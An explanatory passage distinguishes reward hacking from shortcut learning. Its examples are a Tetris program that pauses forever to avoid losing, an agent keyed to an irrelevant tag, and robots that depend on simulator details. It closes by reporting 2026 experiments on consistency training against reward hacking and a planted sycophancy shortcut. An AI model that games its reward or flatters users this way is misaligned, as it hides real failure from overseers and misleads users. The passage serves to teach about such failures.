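Reward hacking differs more from shortcut learning. The program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing did not need a misleading cue, and its strategy would keep working in every later game with the same scoring. The fault was in the scoring, so the designers would have to change that rather than the training examples. Agents trained on rewards can also learn ordinary shortcuts, as did the agent that learned to search the web when it saw an irrelevant tag. Robots trained in simulation may rely on details of the simulator, and varying its colours, textures and lighting reduces the problem.

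In Africa and Mani's 2026 experiments, consistency training reduced reward hacking more often than it reduced the planted shortcut of agreeing with the user. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that the two problems have different causes. It does show that we can't assume a remedy for one will work for the other.
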